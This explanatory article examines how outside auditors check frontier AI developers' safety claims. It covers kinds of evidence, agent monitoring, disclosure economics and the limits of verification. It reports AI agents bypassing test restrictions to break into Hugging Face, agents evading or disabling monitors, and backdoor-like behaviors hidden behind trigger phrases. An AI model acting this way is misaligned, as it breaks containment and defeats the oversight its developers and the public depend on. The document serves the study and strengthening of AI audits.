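# What frontier AI developers can credibly show outside auditors, and how much auditors can check

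## What does a developer show an outside auditor?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The handful of companies that train them keep almost all the evidence about the models' behavior internal. An outside audit is meant to let other people rely on that evidence without seeing all of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", along with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors base both on deep, secure access to non-public information.

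Three parties have a stake in an audit. The developer trains the model, holds the evidence and makes claims, which are statements that evidence could support or refute. The auditor is an independent outside person or body that checks the developer's claims or practices, and has to rely on what the developer hands over. The third party is everyone who relies on the result: customers, investors, insurers, governments and the wider public. They usually see only the published report, so they have to rely on the auditor.

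Auditors have little bargaining power. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio uses to report its working conditions states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. Auditors also vary in how independent they are of developers. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an auditor in September 2026, also has a contract to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products, but it has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

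What developers show outside auditors became an urgent question in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by running code and using tools) bypassed the internet restrictions in an internal OpenAI test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which weak monitoring and containment let agents evade oversight or reach outside systems. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedded assessment, an audit in which outsiders work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

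By late November the two companies had made different amounts of progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that none of the four could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Judged by the wording of the promise, the critics have the stronger case. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which describes six weeks of work due to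 start in early December, acknowledges that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators in the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### The kinds of model evidence

Model evidence is anything that bears on how a model behaves or how its developer manages it. OpenAI's November list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, includes saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and talks with the engineers. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in what they can show.

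The most familiar thing a developer can show an auditor is the model itself. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) received the finished version, a second version without the usual safety restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, which is the working text a model writes before it answers. An auditor who can run the model can choose the questions, and the developer cannot pick the answers. But the auditor learns only how the model behaves in the situations the auditor sets up, and models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs has black-box access. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed in training, and its internal activations, which are the values the network computes as it handles an input. Those activations may carry traces of information that never appears in the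 text the model produces.

A transcript records an agent's work on one task step by step, including its instructions, its reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. Transcripts of ordinary work inside the company are the nearest thing to direct evidence of conduct, because nobody staged the situation. A single transcript can prove that a harmful act took place, but even a large set of harmless transcripts can't prove that none did.

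Training records show what the developer rewarded. An auditor needs them to investigate, for example, whether training gives a model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls, the first question listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer's own test results are easier to hand over but harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point out that public accounts of such tests rarely give the exact conditions, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

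Internal documents can show what a company knew and how it reasoned. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which checked a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, drew on evidence that included five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

Staff testimony can help auditors decide where to look, but it is a poor form of measurement. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to twelve times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into them and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR instead estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its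 models than before, and arrived at about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Sometimes the auditor gets only a company attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true, which the auditor relies on without checking. The commentator thezvi quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, works at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

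### One claim, from raw record to published finding

Suppose a developer states that its monitoring catches harmful actions by its internal AI agents. That claim covers events like this invented one. An agent told to speed up some slow software tests finds an employee's password in a file and uses it to enter a server unrelated to the task. The company's computers log the entry, and a transcript records the agent's commands and reasoning. A monitor, often a second AI model, scores the transcript for signs of harm. If the score passes a set threshold, the monitor flags the transcript, and an employee reviews it and either closes the case or escalates it.

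The developer can then count the monitor's flags, but the log records only what the monitor caught, so it can't show what share of harmful actions that was. To estimate that share, the developer has to run the monitor on cases where it already knows the answer. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI did this with recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. A safety document then gives the percentage of harmful actions the monitor "catches" without stating the test conditions behind it.

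Charnock and colleagues divide the assessment of monitoring into three questions: whether the monitors cover the agent activity that matters, whether they reliably flag harm in what they cover, and whether people review the flags properly. An auditor needs separate evidence for each. To check coverage, the auditor compares a list of every place where agents run with a list of the places that are monitored. To check flagging, the auditor plants harmful actions and counts how many the monitors catch, much as a METR employee did for three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. To check review, the auditor samples old flags and traces what staff did about each.

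Gaps in coverage, detection and response compound. Suppose monitors cover 90% of agent activity and flag 80% of the harmful actions within it, and staff respond correctly to 90% of those flags. The company then deals with 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of harmful actions, even though no single figure looks alarming. This assumes that harm is spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored activity. An agent trying to avoid notice would act where there was no monitoring, so the true share could be lower.

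The auditor's draft then goes to the developer, which may ask for cuts. The final version might read, "In October, the monitors we examined flagged most of the attacks we tried." This is much narrower than the developer's original sentence because it is limited to one month, a subset of monitors and a set of attacks. Brundage and colleagues want such conditions stated explicitly in findings, because a change to a model or its surrounding software can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

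### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing a company

Press reports use "evaluation" for three activities that support very different conclusions. One is testing a model, which means giving it questions or scenarios and analysing what it does. Outsiders can do this in days with the kind of access customers have, and the results apply to one version of one model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself.

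To verify a claim, an auditor starts with a statement the developer has committed to. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A test score could not have shown where METR agreed and where it disagreed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes basing the whole audit on this approach, with auditors trying to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. But the developer writes those claims, so an auditor who checks nothing else may never examine a subject the developer left out.

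Auditing a company means examining how it uses its models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions, and whether it follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues argue for this wider view because a sound verdict on one component can be mistaken for a verdict on the whole. OpenAI's earlier *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) covered evaluations of models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims, but not the company's own conduct. The arrangements of November 2026 give outsiders a closer look at OpenAI's systems, but thezvi objects that none of the four engagements addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

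### Why developers do not publish everything

Auditors need privileged access because developers don't publish all their evidence. If they did, any competent outsider could check it. Brundage and colleagues want far more scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that many details are legitimately confidential and that others mean little without expert interpretation.

Trade secrets are one reason developers withhold information. Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. It also says that some safety material could help malicious actors, which is plausible because a full account of what a monitor misses would help people evade it. Personal data raises a different problem, because a developer that has arranged not to see the records has none to show an auditor. OpenAI, for example, has previewed a system that searches customers' content for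 signs of serious abuse without letting OpenAI's staff see the content, and then keeps only narrow signals of any abuse found.

Confidentiality still keeps important evidence from readers. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence, which was that details of what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so add to the risks that worry METR. That argument is fair here because the audit was about the means of going faster, but it would be a poor reason to hide, say, the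 share of planted attacks that a monitor caught, which is of little use to a competitor.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information and having the auditor state whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. METR had the right to make such a statement and did so. A reader then knows that important evidence is missing, but not what it would have shown.

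### Selection, uncheckable claims and unread evidence

An audit can fall far short even when nobody lies. In an invented example, a developer holds 100,000 transcripts of work by its internal agents. In 100 of them, or one in a thousand, an agent did something harmful. The auditor does not know this number, and the developer may not know it either.

Suppose the developer hands over 5,000 transcripts, all genuine, and none of the 100 is among them. This is selective disclosure, which means showing true evidence that favours one's case and withholding the rest. It is possible even under verifiable disclosure, where a party can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The auditor sees a clean record and has to ask how the developer chose the 5,000. Transluce faces a similar problem at OpenAI. It can request more access as the work goes on, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will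 publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what access Transluce was denied.

To check a developer's claim that it holds no other transcripts, the auditor would need to compare the transcripts with a separate record, such as server logs. In the Hugging Face investigation, the auditors had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Other claims are hard to check because of their form. One of the four that Apollo Research will assess is that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". A single transcript could refute this claim, but a search that finds no attempts supports it only to the extent that the search would have detected one.

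The auditor might insist on seeing everything, and get it. At ten minutes a transcript, 100,000 transcripts take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. An auditor's attention (its time, expertise and effort) covers only a small fraction of that. A thousand transcripts picked at random would contain one harmful case on average. The usual solution is screening, a quick, error-prone first pass over all the material that picks out items for a close check, which is slower and more accurate. The three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really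 hard to understand".

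## What can an auditor infer from evidence the developer selected?

Even an auditor that reads and understands everything it receives must decide what to infer from what is missing, because the developer chose what to hand over. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980. They wrote about salesmen, company managers and investors rather than AI, so the AI examples in this section illustrate their reasoning and are not findings about any company.

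### Why silence can give a bad result away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, a seller who can hide evidence but cannot fake it ends up showing all of it. Economists call this unraveling.

In a simple case, a developer has run one safety test, scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores being safer. Before seeing any evidence, the auditor considers every score equally likely. The developer can show the true score or stay silent. The auditor's assessment is the score the auditor expects given what it has seen, and the developer wants that assessment to be as high as possible.

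Suppose an auditor treats silence as uninformative and assigns a silent developer the average score, 0.5. Every developer with a higher score then does better by disclosing it. Those that stay silent have scores below 0.5, averaging 0.25. Once the auditor realizes this and lowers its assessment of silent developers to 0.25, those with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 have a reason to disclose, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. Repeating this reasoning keeps halving the assessment toward 0, so every developer except the very worst discloses, and the worst gains nothing by staying silent.

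Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a more general proof, which he credits in essence to Grossman. His salesman may make any true statement, whether exact or vague. Write x for the salesman's evidence, r(x) for his report and θ for the quality of the product. He always has the option of reporting x exactly, so the report he prefers must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full evidence would:

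E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average, so both sides have the same average, E[θ]. Since the left side is never lower than the right, the two must be equal, which means the buyer learns everything that matters for the purchase.

An auditor can also use the proof to interpret vague claims. If a developer states that its monitor catches "at least 70%" of harmful actions, the auditor should assume 70%, because a developer with 80% would have said 80%. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". It only leads to disclosure if the buyer responds to evidence. Milgrom's game has another solution, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act on whatever he learns. An AI company has just as little reason to disclose evidence to people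 who have already made up their minds about it.

### How well the premises fit AI developers

Unraveling requires evidence that the developer cannot fake. This condition holds fairly well when the auditor runs the model, and less well for logs and transcripts from the developer's own systems. The rest of this section assumes that it holds.

The auditor also has to know which results the developer would like to show. Milgrom's salesman always wants to sell more, and better evidence always helps him do so, but AI developers have several audiences who want different things. A high score on a test of biological knowledge would please a pharmaceutical customer but worry a safety auditor, so a developer that withholds its score might be hiding a low one or a high one. This makes withheld capability results hard to interpret. It is easier to interpret a developer's decision not to report the share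 of planted attacks that a monitor caught, since every audience prefers a higher number.

In full unraveling, developers disclose everything because outsiders assume the worst about whatever is withheld. This requires that disclosure itself does the developer no harm and that a better assessment is worth having. Both conditions are doubtful here. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the case of Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the incident. Outsiders knew that the company must have relevant evidence, such as the technical choices it had made. If they had assumed the worst, Microsoft would have had a strong reason to correct them. Casper and colleagues think publishing was not in the company's public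 relations interest, which suggests that silence hurt it less than disclosure would have. This single episode, from a paper that argues for more regulation, can't show how common such silence is, but it is hard to reconcile with full unraveling.

The premise that the auditor knows what evidence exists fits AI developers worst, because a developer can run any number of internal tests without an outsider hearing of them. Milgrom acknowledges that his version of this premise is extreme, since the buyer in his model can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

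### When the auditor cannot tell whether a test took place

In 1985, Ronald Dye analyzed the case where the seller may have nothing to show. In our example, the safety score is still uniform between 0 and 1, but there is now a probability q that the developer never ran the test. A developer without a result cannot prove that it has none, so the auditor cannot distinguish it from one that is hiding a failure.

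Let t be the cut-off below which a developer keeps its result quiet. Silence can then arise in two ways. With probability q there is no result, and the expected score is 1/2. With probability (1 − q)t there is a result below t, and the expected score is t/2. The auditor's assessment of a silent developer is the weighted average:

[q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t].

A developer whose score is exactly t gets the same assessment from showing it as from staying silent, so this average must equal t. Multiplying out gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

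t = √q / (1 + √q).

If a quarter of developers never ran the test (q = 0.25), then t is 0.5/1.5, or one third, and developers that did run it hide the lowest third of results. Half of the silent developers therefore never ran the test and half are hiding a low score, but the auditor assigns all of them 1/3. That is too high for the developers hiding results, whose scores average 1/6, and too low for those that ran no test, whose expected score is 1/2.

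This auditor is already drawing the best possible inference, so being more suspicious would not help. If it treated every silence as a zero, it would be badly wrong about the half that had nothing to hide.

Because the formula uses the square root of q, a small doubt about whether the test took place lets developers hide a much larger share of results. When the auditor is 99% sure that the test took place, q is 0.01 and developers can still hide the lowest 9% of results, which are the ones that matter most in a safety audit.

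The calculation assumes that developers skip tests for reasons unrelated to safety. If they tend to skip tests they expect to fail, a missing test suggests a low score, so developers gain less by withholding a poor result and appearing not to have run the test. If untested models would score 0.25 on average rather than 0.5, and q stays at 0.25, the cut-off falls from 0.33 to about 0.19.

Doubt about how much evidence exists has similar effects when the evidence is a long record. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2022) studies a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to outside investors. Investors do not know when the private period began, so the manager can leave out the early part of the record and show only the later part. Suppose the weekly results were bad, bad, good, bad, good, good. The full record has as many good weeks as bad, while the last two weeks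 and the last four each have two more good weeks than bad. Jiang finds that the manager shows at least the last four weeks, including the bad one, because a fund with only a two-week record could not produce them.

A developer that picks the start date of the monitoring records it hands over can leave out earlier failures. Including a few failures doesn't show that the records are complete, though it may look like candor.

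Auditors face the same problem in staff interviews. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* points out that a listener often has to judge what a witness knows as well as what happened. An engineer who mentions no incidents may be concealing one or may never have heard of any.

### When disclosure is costly

A developer may also have an innocent reason to withhold a result that everyone knows it has, such as the cost of disclosure, which Robert Verrecchia added to the theory in 1983. In the single-score example, if the auditor knows that the developer ran the test and disclosure costs the developer c, on the same scale as the assessment, then showing a score of t is worth t − c. If the developer withholds all scores below t, silence is worth t/2, the average of the hidden scores. The two are equal when t = 2c, so the developer withholds the lowest fifth of results when c is 0.1 and all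 of them when c is 0.5 or more.

The auditor's assessment of the silent group is now right on average, though it underrates the better developers in the group. Developers withhold 20% of results if the only cause of silence is a cost of 0.1, and 33% if the only cause is a 25% chance that the developer ran no test. When both causes are present, they withhold about 44%.

The main economic argument for confidential audits is that developers lose less by showing results to an auditor than by publishing them, so they withhold fewer. If a developer would lose 0.2 by publishing a result, because competitors and attackers would read it, it withholds the lowest 40% of results from the public. If it would lose 0.02 by showing the result privately to an auditor, it withholds only the lowest 4% from the auditor. The public then depends on what the auditor is allowed to say, as it did with METR's redacted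 report on Anthropic.

A developer can also exaggerate the harm from disclosing evidence, so the auditor has to assess "we cannot show this because it would help attackers" as it would any other claim.

### Choosing from many results

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer has one result to show or hide. In practice, developers run tests many times, with different instructions, settings and model versions, and can choose which results to show.

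Suppose a test gives a model the chance to do something harmful, and a dangerous model misbehaves in 80% of runs while a safe one misbehaves in 5%. If the developer runs the test only once, a clean result is useful evidence, because it is almost five times (0.95/0.20) as likely to come from the safe model. Now suppose the developer makes ten independent runs and reports only the best. The dangerous model produces at least one clean run with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the safe model almost always does. The same clean transcript is now only about 1.1 times as likely to come from the safe model, so it is nearly worthless as evidence. If the developer reported all ten runs and all were clean, that would be overwhelming evidence of safety.

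The same is true of numerical scores. If a model's scores across runs follow a bell curve with a true average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of ten runs will average about 0.88 and the best of a hundred about 0.93. An auditor who knows the number of runs can correct for this. In one version of Milgrom's sales game, the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman reports the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that every missing piece is no better than the worst one shown, an inference that depends on knowing N.

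With a large dataset, the developer can be subtler and delete just enough to make the rest look natural. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, models a sender who can drop observations but not invent them. The receiver knows what data from a good product and from a bad product look like, but not how much data the sender started with.

One of Gao's examples concerns an algorithm that predicts rain. These are the shares of each outcome for a good and a bad algorithm, together with what the owner of a bad algorithm would have to delete from 1,500 predictions to imitate 1,000 predictions by a good one:

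| Outcome | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm | Bad owner has | Bad owner shows | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted dry, stayed dry | 60% | 40% | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Predicted rain, it rained | 20% | 20% | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Predicted rain, stayed dry | 10% | 30% | 450 | 100 | 350 |
| Predicted dry, it rained | 10% | 10% | 150 | 100 | 50 |

The owner also deletes some correct predictions, because removing only the errors would leave proportions that no real algorithm produces. The remaining data exactly matches the record of a good algorithm, so the only trace of the deletion is the size of the dataset. In general, the owner of a bad algorithm needs r times as much data as the owner of a good one. To find r, divide each outcome's share under the good algorithm by its share under the bad one, and take the largest result. Here r is 60/40, or 1.5.

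A rational receiver therefore judges a dataset by its size. Gao considers a case where good and bad algorithms are equally common and most owners have a moderate amount of data. If the dataset is larger than two thirds of the possible maximum, the receiver can be certain that the algorithm is good, because no owner of a bad algorithm could produce that much. If it is smaller than one third, the receiver lowers the probability that the algorithm is good from 50% to 4/13, or 31%, even though the data look perfect. Judging by size hurts honest owners who have little data and helps owners of bad algorithms who have plenty.

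The rarer harmful behavior is among AI agents, the smaller the share of transcripts a developer has to delete to hide a bad safety record, and the more precisely an auditor has to know the original total to notice. Suppose that 0.1% of agent transcripts contain something harmful at a well-run company and 1% do at a badly run one. The outcome that matters for Gao's ratio is now "harmless", with shares of 99.9% and 99%, so r is only about 1.009. A badly run company with 100,000 transcripts, 1,000 of them harmful, can delete 901 of the harmful ones and hand over the remaining 99,099, which have the same 0.1% rate of harm as a well-run company's. To notice the deletion, the auditor would have to know the original number of transcripts to within 1%.

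Gao concludes that nobody can detect strategic omission from the distribution of the disclosed data without also having some idea of how much data the sender ought to have. If the receiver knows that amount exactly, unraveling returns.

### Do people read silence skeptically enough?

These calculations assume that the reader draws the right conclusion from missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it, and the receiver then acted on what they had learned. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about the missing information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations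 were accurate on average.

Extending the test-score example shows how much this could matter. Suppose everyone knows that the test took place and that disclosure is free, but a share n of the audience assigns the average score of 0.5 when the developer is silent, while the rest reason correctly. A developer that wants to maximize the audience's average assessment hides every score below n/(1 + n). If half the audience is naive, the developer hides the lowest third of results, the same as with a 25% chance that no test took place.

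Professional auditors should be less naive than participants in laboratory experiments, but the people who read their reports may not be. Feedback is also scarce in this field, because a reader who was too trusting about a withheld result may never learn of the mistake.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use evidence that is true but incomplete. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could rely on their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group.

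Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. The label was true but incomplete, like a high benchmark score, which a flawed model can also achieve. Another group of 30, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which revealed the bad ones.

Participants earned 30 coins for each correct decision, or up to 300 for each set of ten. With three bad systems, the label raised earnings by 36 coins per set, a little more than one extra correct decision. With six bad systems, it raised them by 24. With nine, it raised them by 8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, while full information raised them by 91.

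Bayes' rule explains much of the pattern. When three systems are bad, seven good systems and one bad one carry the high label, so a system with that label is good with probability 7/8. The probability falls to 4/6 with six bad systems and 1/4 with nine. The same label is thus less likely to indicate a good system when more bad systems can also earn it.

Participants who saw no labels overestimated the share of bad systems when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and they did not improve significantly over 30 rounds. Feedback alone therefore probably won't teach people how much to distrust the systems in a market. Even participants who could identify a good system with certainty delegated only 58% of their decisions to the AI systems.

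Erlei and colleagues set the labels themselves, so no seller in the experiment decided what to reveal. A low label always identified a bad system. If disclosure had been voluntary, sellers of bad systems would have shown no label, and buyers would have had to infer low quality from its absence. That is a harder task, and the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment did badly at it.

### What the auditor must know about the missing evidence

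An auditor can learn from a developer's silence only if the auditor knows that the developer had something to disclose. A register of tests would help if the developer entered each test before knowing the result. Otherwise, the developer could register only the tests that went well. Each entry would have to state the model version, the settings and the planned number of runs, so that the developer could not later report ten attempts as one.

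Dye's formula suggests that developers could hide more than the lowest 5% of results unless the auditor were about 99.7% sure that any given test took place. A register that the developer fills in without supervision can't provide that certainty, so the auditor would have to check it against separate records, as with transcripts.

When a developer provides a sample of items such as transcripts, the auditor needs to know how many there are in total and how the developer chose the sample. If the auditor instead draws the sample at random from a complete list, the developer no longer chooses the sample, and the auditor mainly needs to check that the list is complete.

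The auditor also needs to know why evidence is missing. If publishing a result would do harm, the auditor can ask to see it in confidence, and a developer that refuses even this has a weaker excuse. Named refusals, such as those Transluce plans to publish, are useful for the same reason. If readers know that a refused item exists, the developer can justify the refusal only by the harm that disclosure would do.

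A register can also discourage testing. In the example with q at 0.25, a developer without a register can expect an assessment of 5/9 on average if it runs the test, because it can hide a bad score and get 1/3 instead. If it doesn't run the test, it gets 1/3. With a perfect register, it can expect 1/2 whether it runs the test or openly does not, so it is better off not testing if the test takes any money or effort. A register therefore needs to come with a list of tests the developer must run, or with an auditor who can run the missing ones.

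## Which claims about a model can an outsider check?

A developer can hand over all its test results and transcripts and still have made a claim that nobody can check. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, ICML 2026) examined whether an outsider could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable on a six-field rubric for reproducibility.

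The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to the context of the test. Some invented examples show these problems. "Our model strongly resists misuse" is too vague to check. "Our model refuses 94% of harmful requests" is precise, but an outsider needs the requests, the settings and the scoring rules to repeat the test. If the developer publishes all of these but ran the test on a private copy of its own computer network, outsiders still can't repeat it without access to that copy.

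The study is a proof of concept. Its 21% figure depends on its own rubric, and another rubric might give a different share. The sample is also small, so even if the 61 claims were selected at random, the true share could be anywhere between about 13% and 33%. The other 79% of claims could still be true, and an auditor with private access might be able to check them.

*From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study by Mahule, found a similar problem. Mahule used a three-point scale to grade 412 claims from 68 model cards (information sheets that accompany models on Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. Mahule rated 38.1% of all claims as well supported, but only 26.3% of the safety claims.

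Many safety claims are that a model does not do something, which may be one reason outsiders have trouble checking them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which an outside team found that a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons stayed below a set threshold. The paper adds that developers almost never publish the protocol of such a test or the reasons for the threshold. Even if they published both, the claim would still be hard to check, because showing that a behavior is absent is much harder than showing that it exists.

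### Showing that a behavior exists or is absent

Suppose a developer claims that its model never reveals a password it was instructed to keep secret. One leaking prompt refutes the claim, but 10,000 prompts without a leak don't prove it. Similarly, harmless transcripts can't prove that no agent did harm. If the developer instead claims that the model reveals the password in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, a single leak doesn't refute the claim, and the auditor can only test it by estimating the leak rate.

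*Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, to compare checking a reported leak with certifying that there is none. An auditor can easily check a reported leak by running the prompt and looking for the secret in the output. Certifying that there is no leak means ruling out every permitted prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (the word fragments it processes), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens.

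Feng and Stiller prove that certifying that a model is leak-free is co-NP-complete in general, even when the same prompt always gives the same output. This means that no method can supply a short, quickly checkable proof for every leak-free model unless the problem classes NP and co-NP are the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different. If the output is partly random and the developer claims only that leaks are rare, certification is even harder, because the auditor has to bound the probability of a leak for every prompt.

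These results describe the worst case. The proof constructs models that leak a secret exactly when the prompt solves a logic puzzle, so certifying that such a model never leaks is as hard as showing that the puzzle has no solution. It does not show that ordinary training produces models like this. Certification can be easy when a trusted filter replaces every output in which it detects the secret, because the auditor can check the filter instead of searching through prompts. The guarantee covers only leaks that the filter can recognize.

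Feng and Stiller also measured how much a limited search misses. They trained two openly available models on invented 16-character secrets and then trained them to refuse requests for the secrets. For each of 48 combinations of a secret and a trained model version, they ran all 4,096 prompts that a fixed template could produce. In 30 combinations, the model leaked the secret on at least one prompt. An auditor who ran 256 of the prompts, chosen at random, would on average have found no leak in 41% of those 30 combinations, mainly because in 13 of them the model leaked the secret on seven prompts or fewer.

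In the complete search, one combination passed all 4,096 prompts when the computer ran them one at a time, but it leaked a secret on one of them when the computer ran them in groups of eight. A separate search with different prompts also recovered that secret. A finding of "no leak" therefore applies only to the prompts and running conditions the auditor used.

### When an audit needs exponentially many queries

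*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) examines systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to choose actions that earn reward. Many versions of a system can earn nearly the same reward but behave differently in rare situations. The auditor has to work out which version is being audited by choosing situations and seeing how the system would act in them.

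Suppose there are M equally likely versions, and the answer to any one query differs from the usual answer for at most b of them. After n queries, the auditor's chance of identifying the right version is at most

(nb + 1) / M.

If each version does something unusual in just one situation of its own, b is 1. Ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 versions, and the auditor then needs 921 queries for a 90% chance of success. Twenty facts can distinguish about a million versions, and the auditor needs about 940,000 queries for the same chance. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of facts, which explains the "exponential" in the title.

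The bound depends on the unusual behavior being well hidden. Shihab and colleagues illustrate this with a system that takes one of the shortest routes across an 8-by-8 grid. There are 3,432 such routes, but an auditor can identify the system's route with 14 queries by asking for the next step each time. The first answer rules out half the routes. A large number of possible behaviors therefore doesn't make an audit hard if each answer rules out many of them.

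An auditor usually sees one action at a time rather than the probabilities behind it, so finding a subtle hidden behavior takes many more observations. If there are 64 situations that might trigger the behavior, and the trigger raises the chance of some action from 50% to 52%, the auditor needs on the order of 160,000 observations to detect it.

These results show that a long run of queries that turn up no problems can be weak evidence against a behavior that appears only in a few situations, such as one deliberately hidden behind a secret trigger phrase. They don't show that auditing frontier models is hopeless. Shihab and colleagues built their cases to be hard, in simple artificial worlds without language models, and their auditor sees only actions. An auditor with deeper access might find a hidden behavior in another way.

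A developer can make some claims easier to check by narrowing them. An auditor can confirm "in 20,000 runs of these tasks, we recorded no attempt to disable a monitor", but can't confirm "our agents never try to disable their monitors" by testing.

### Five ways to check a claim

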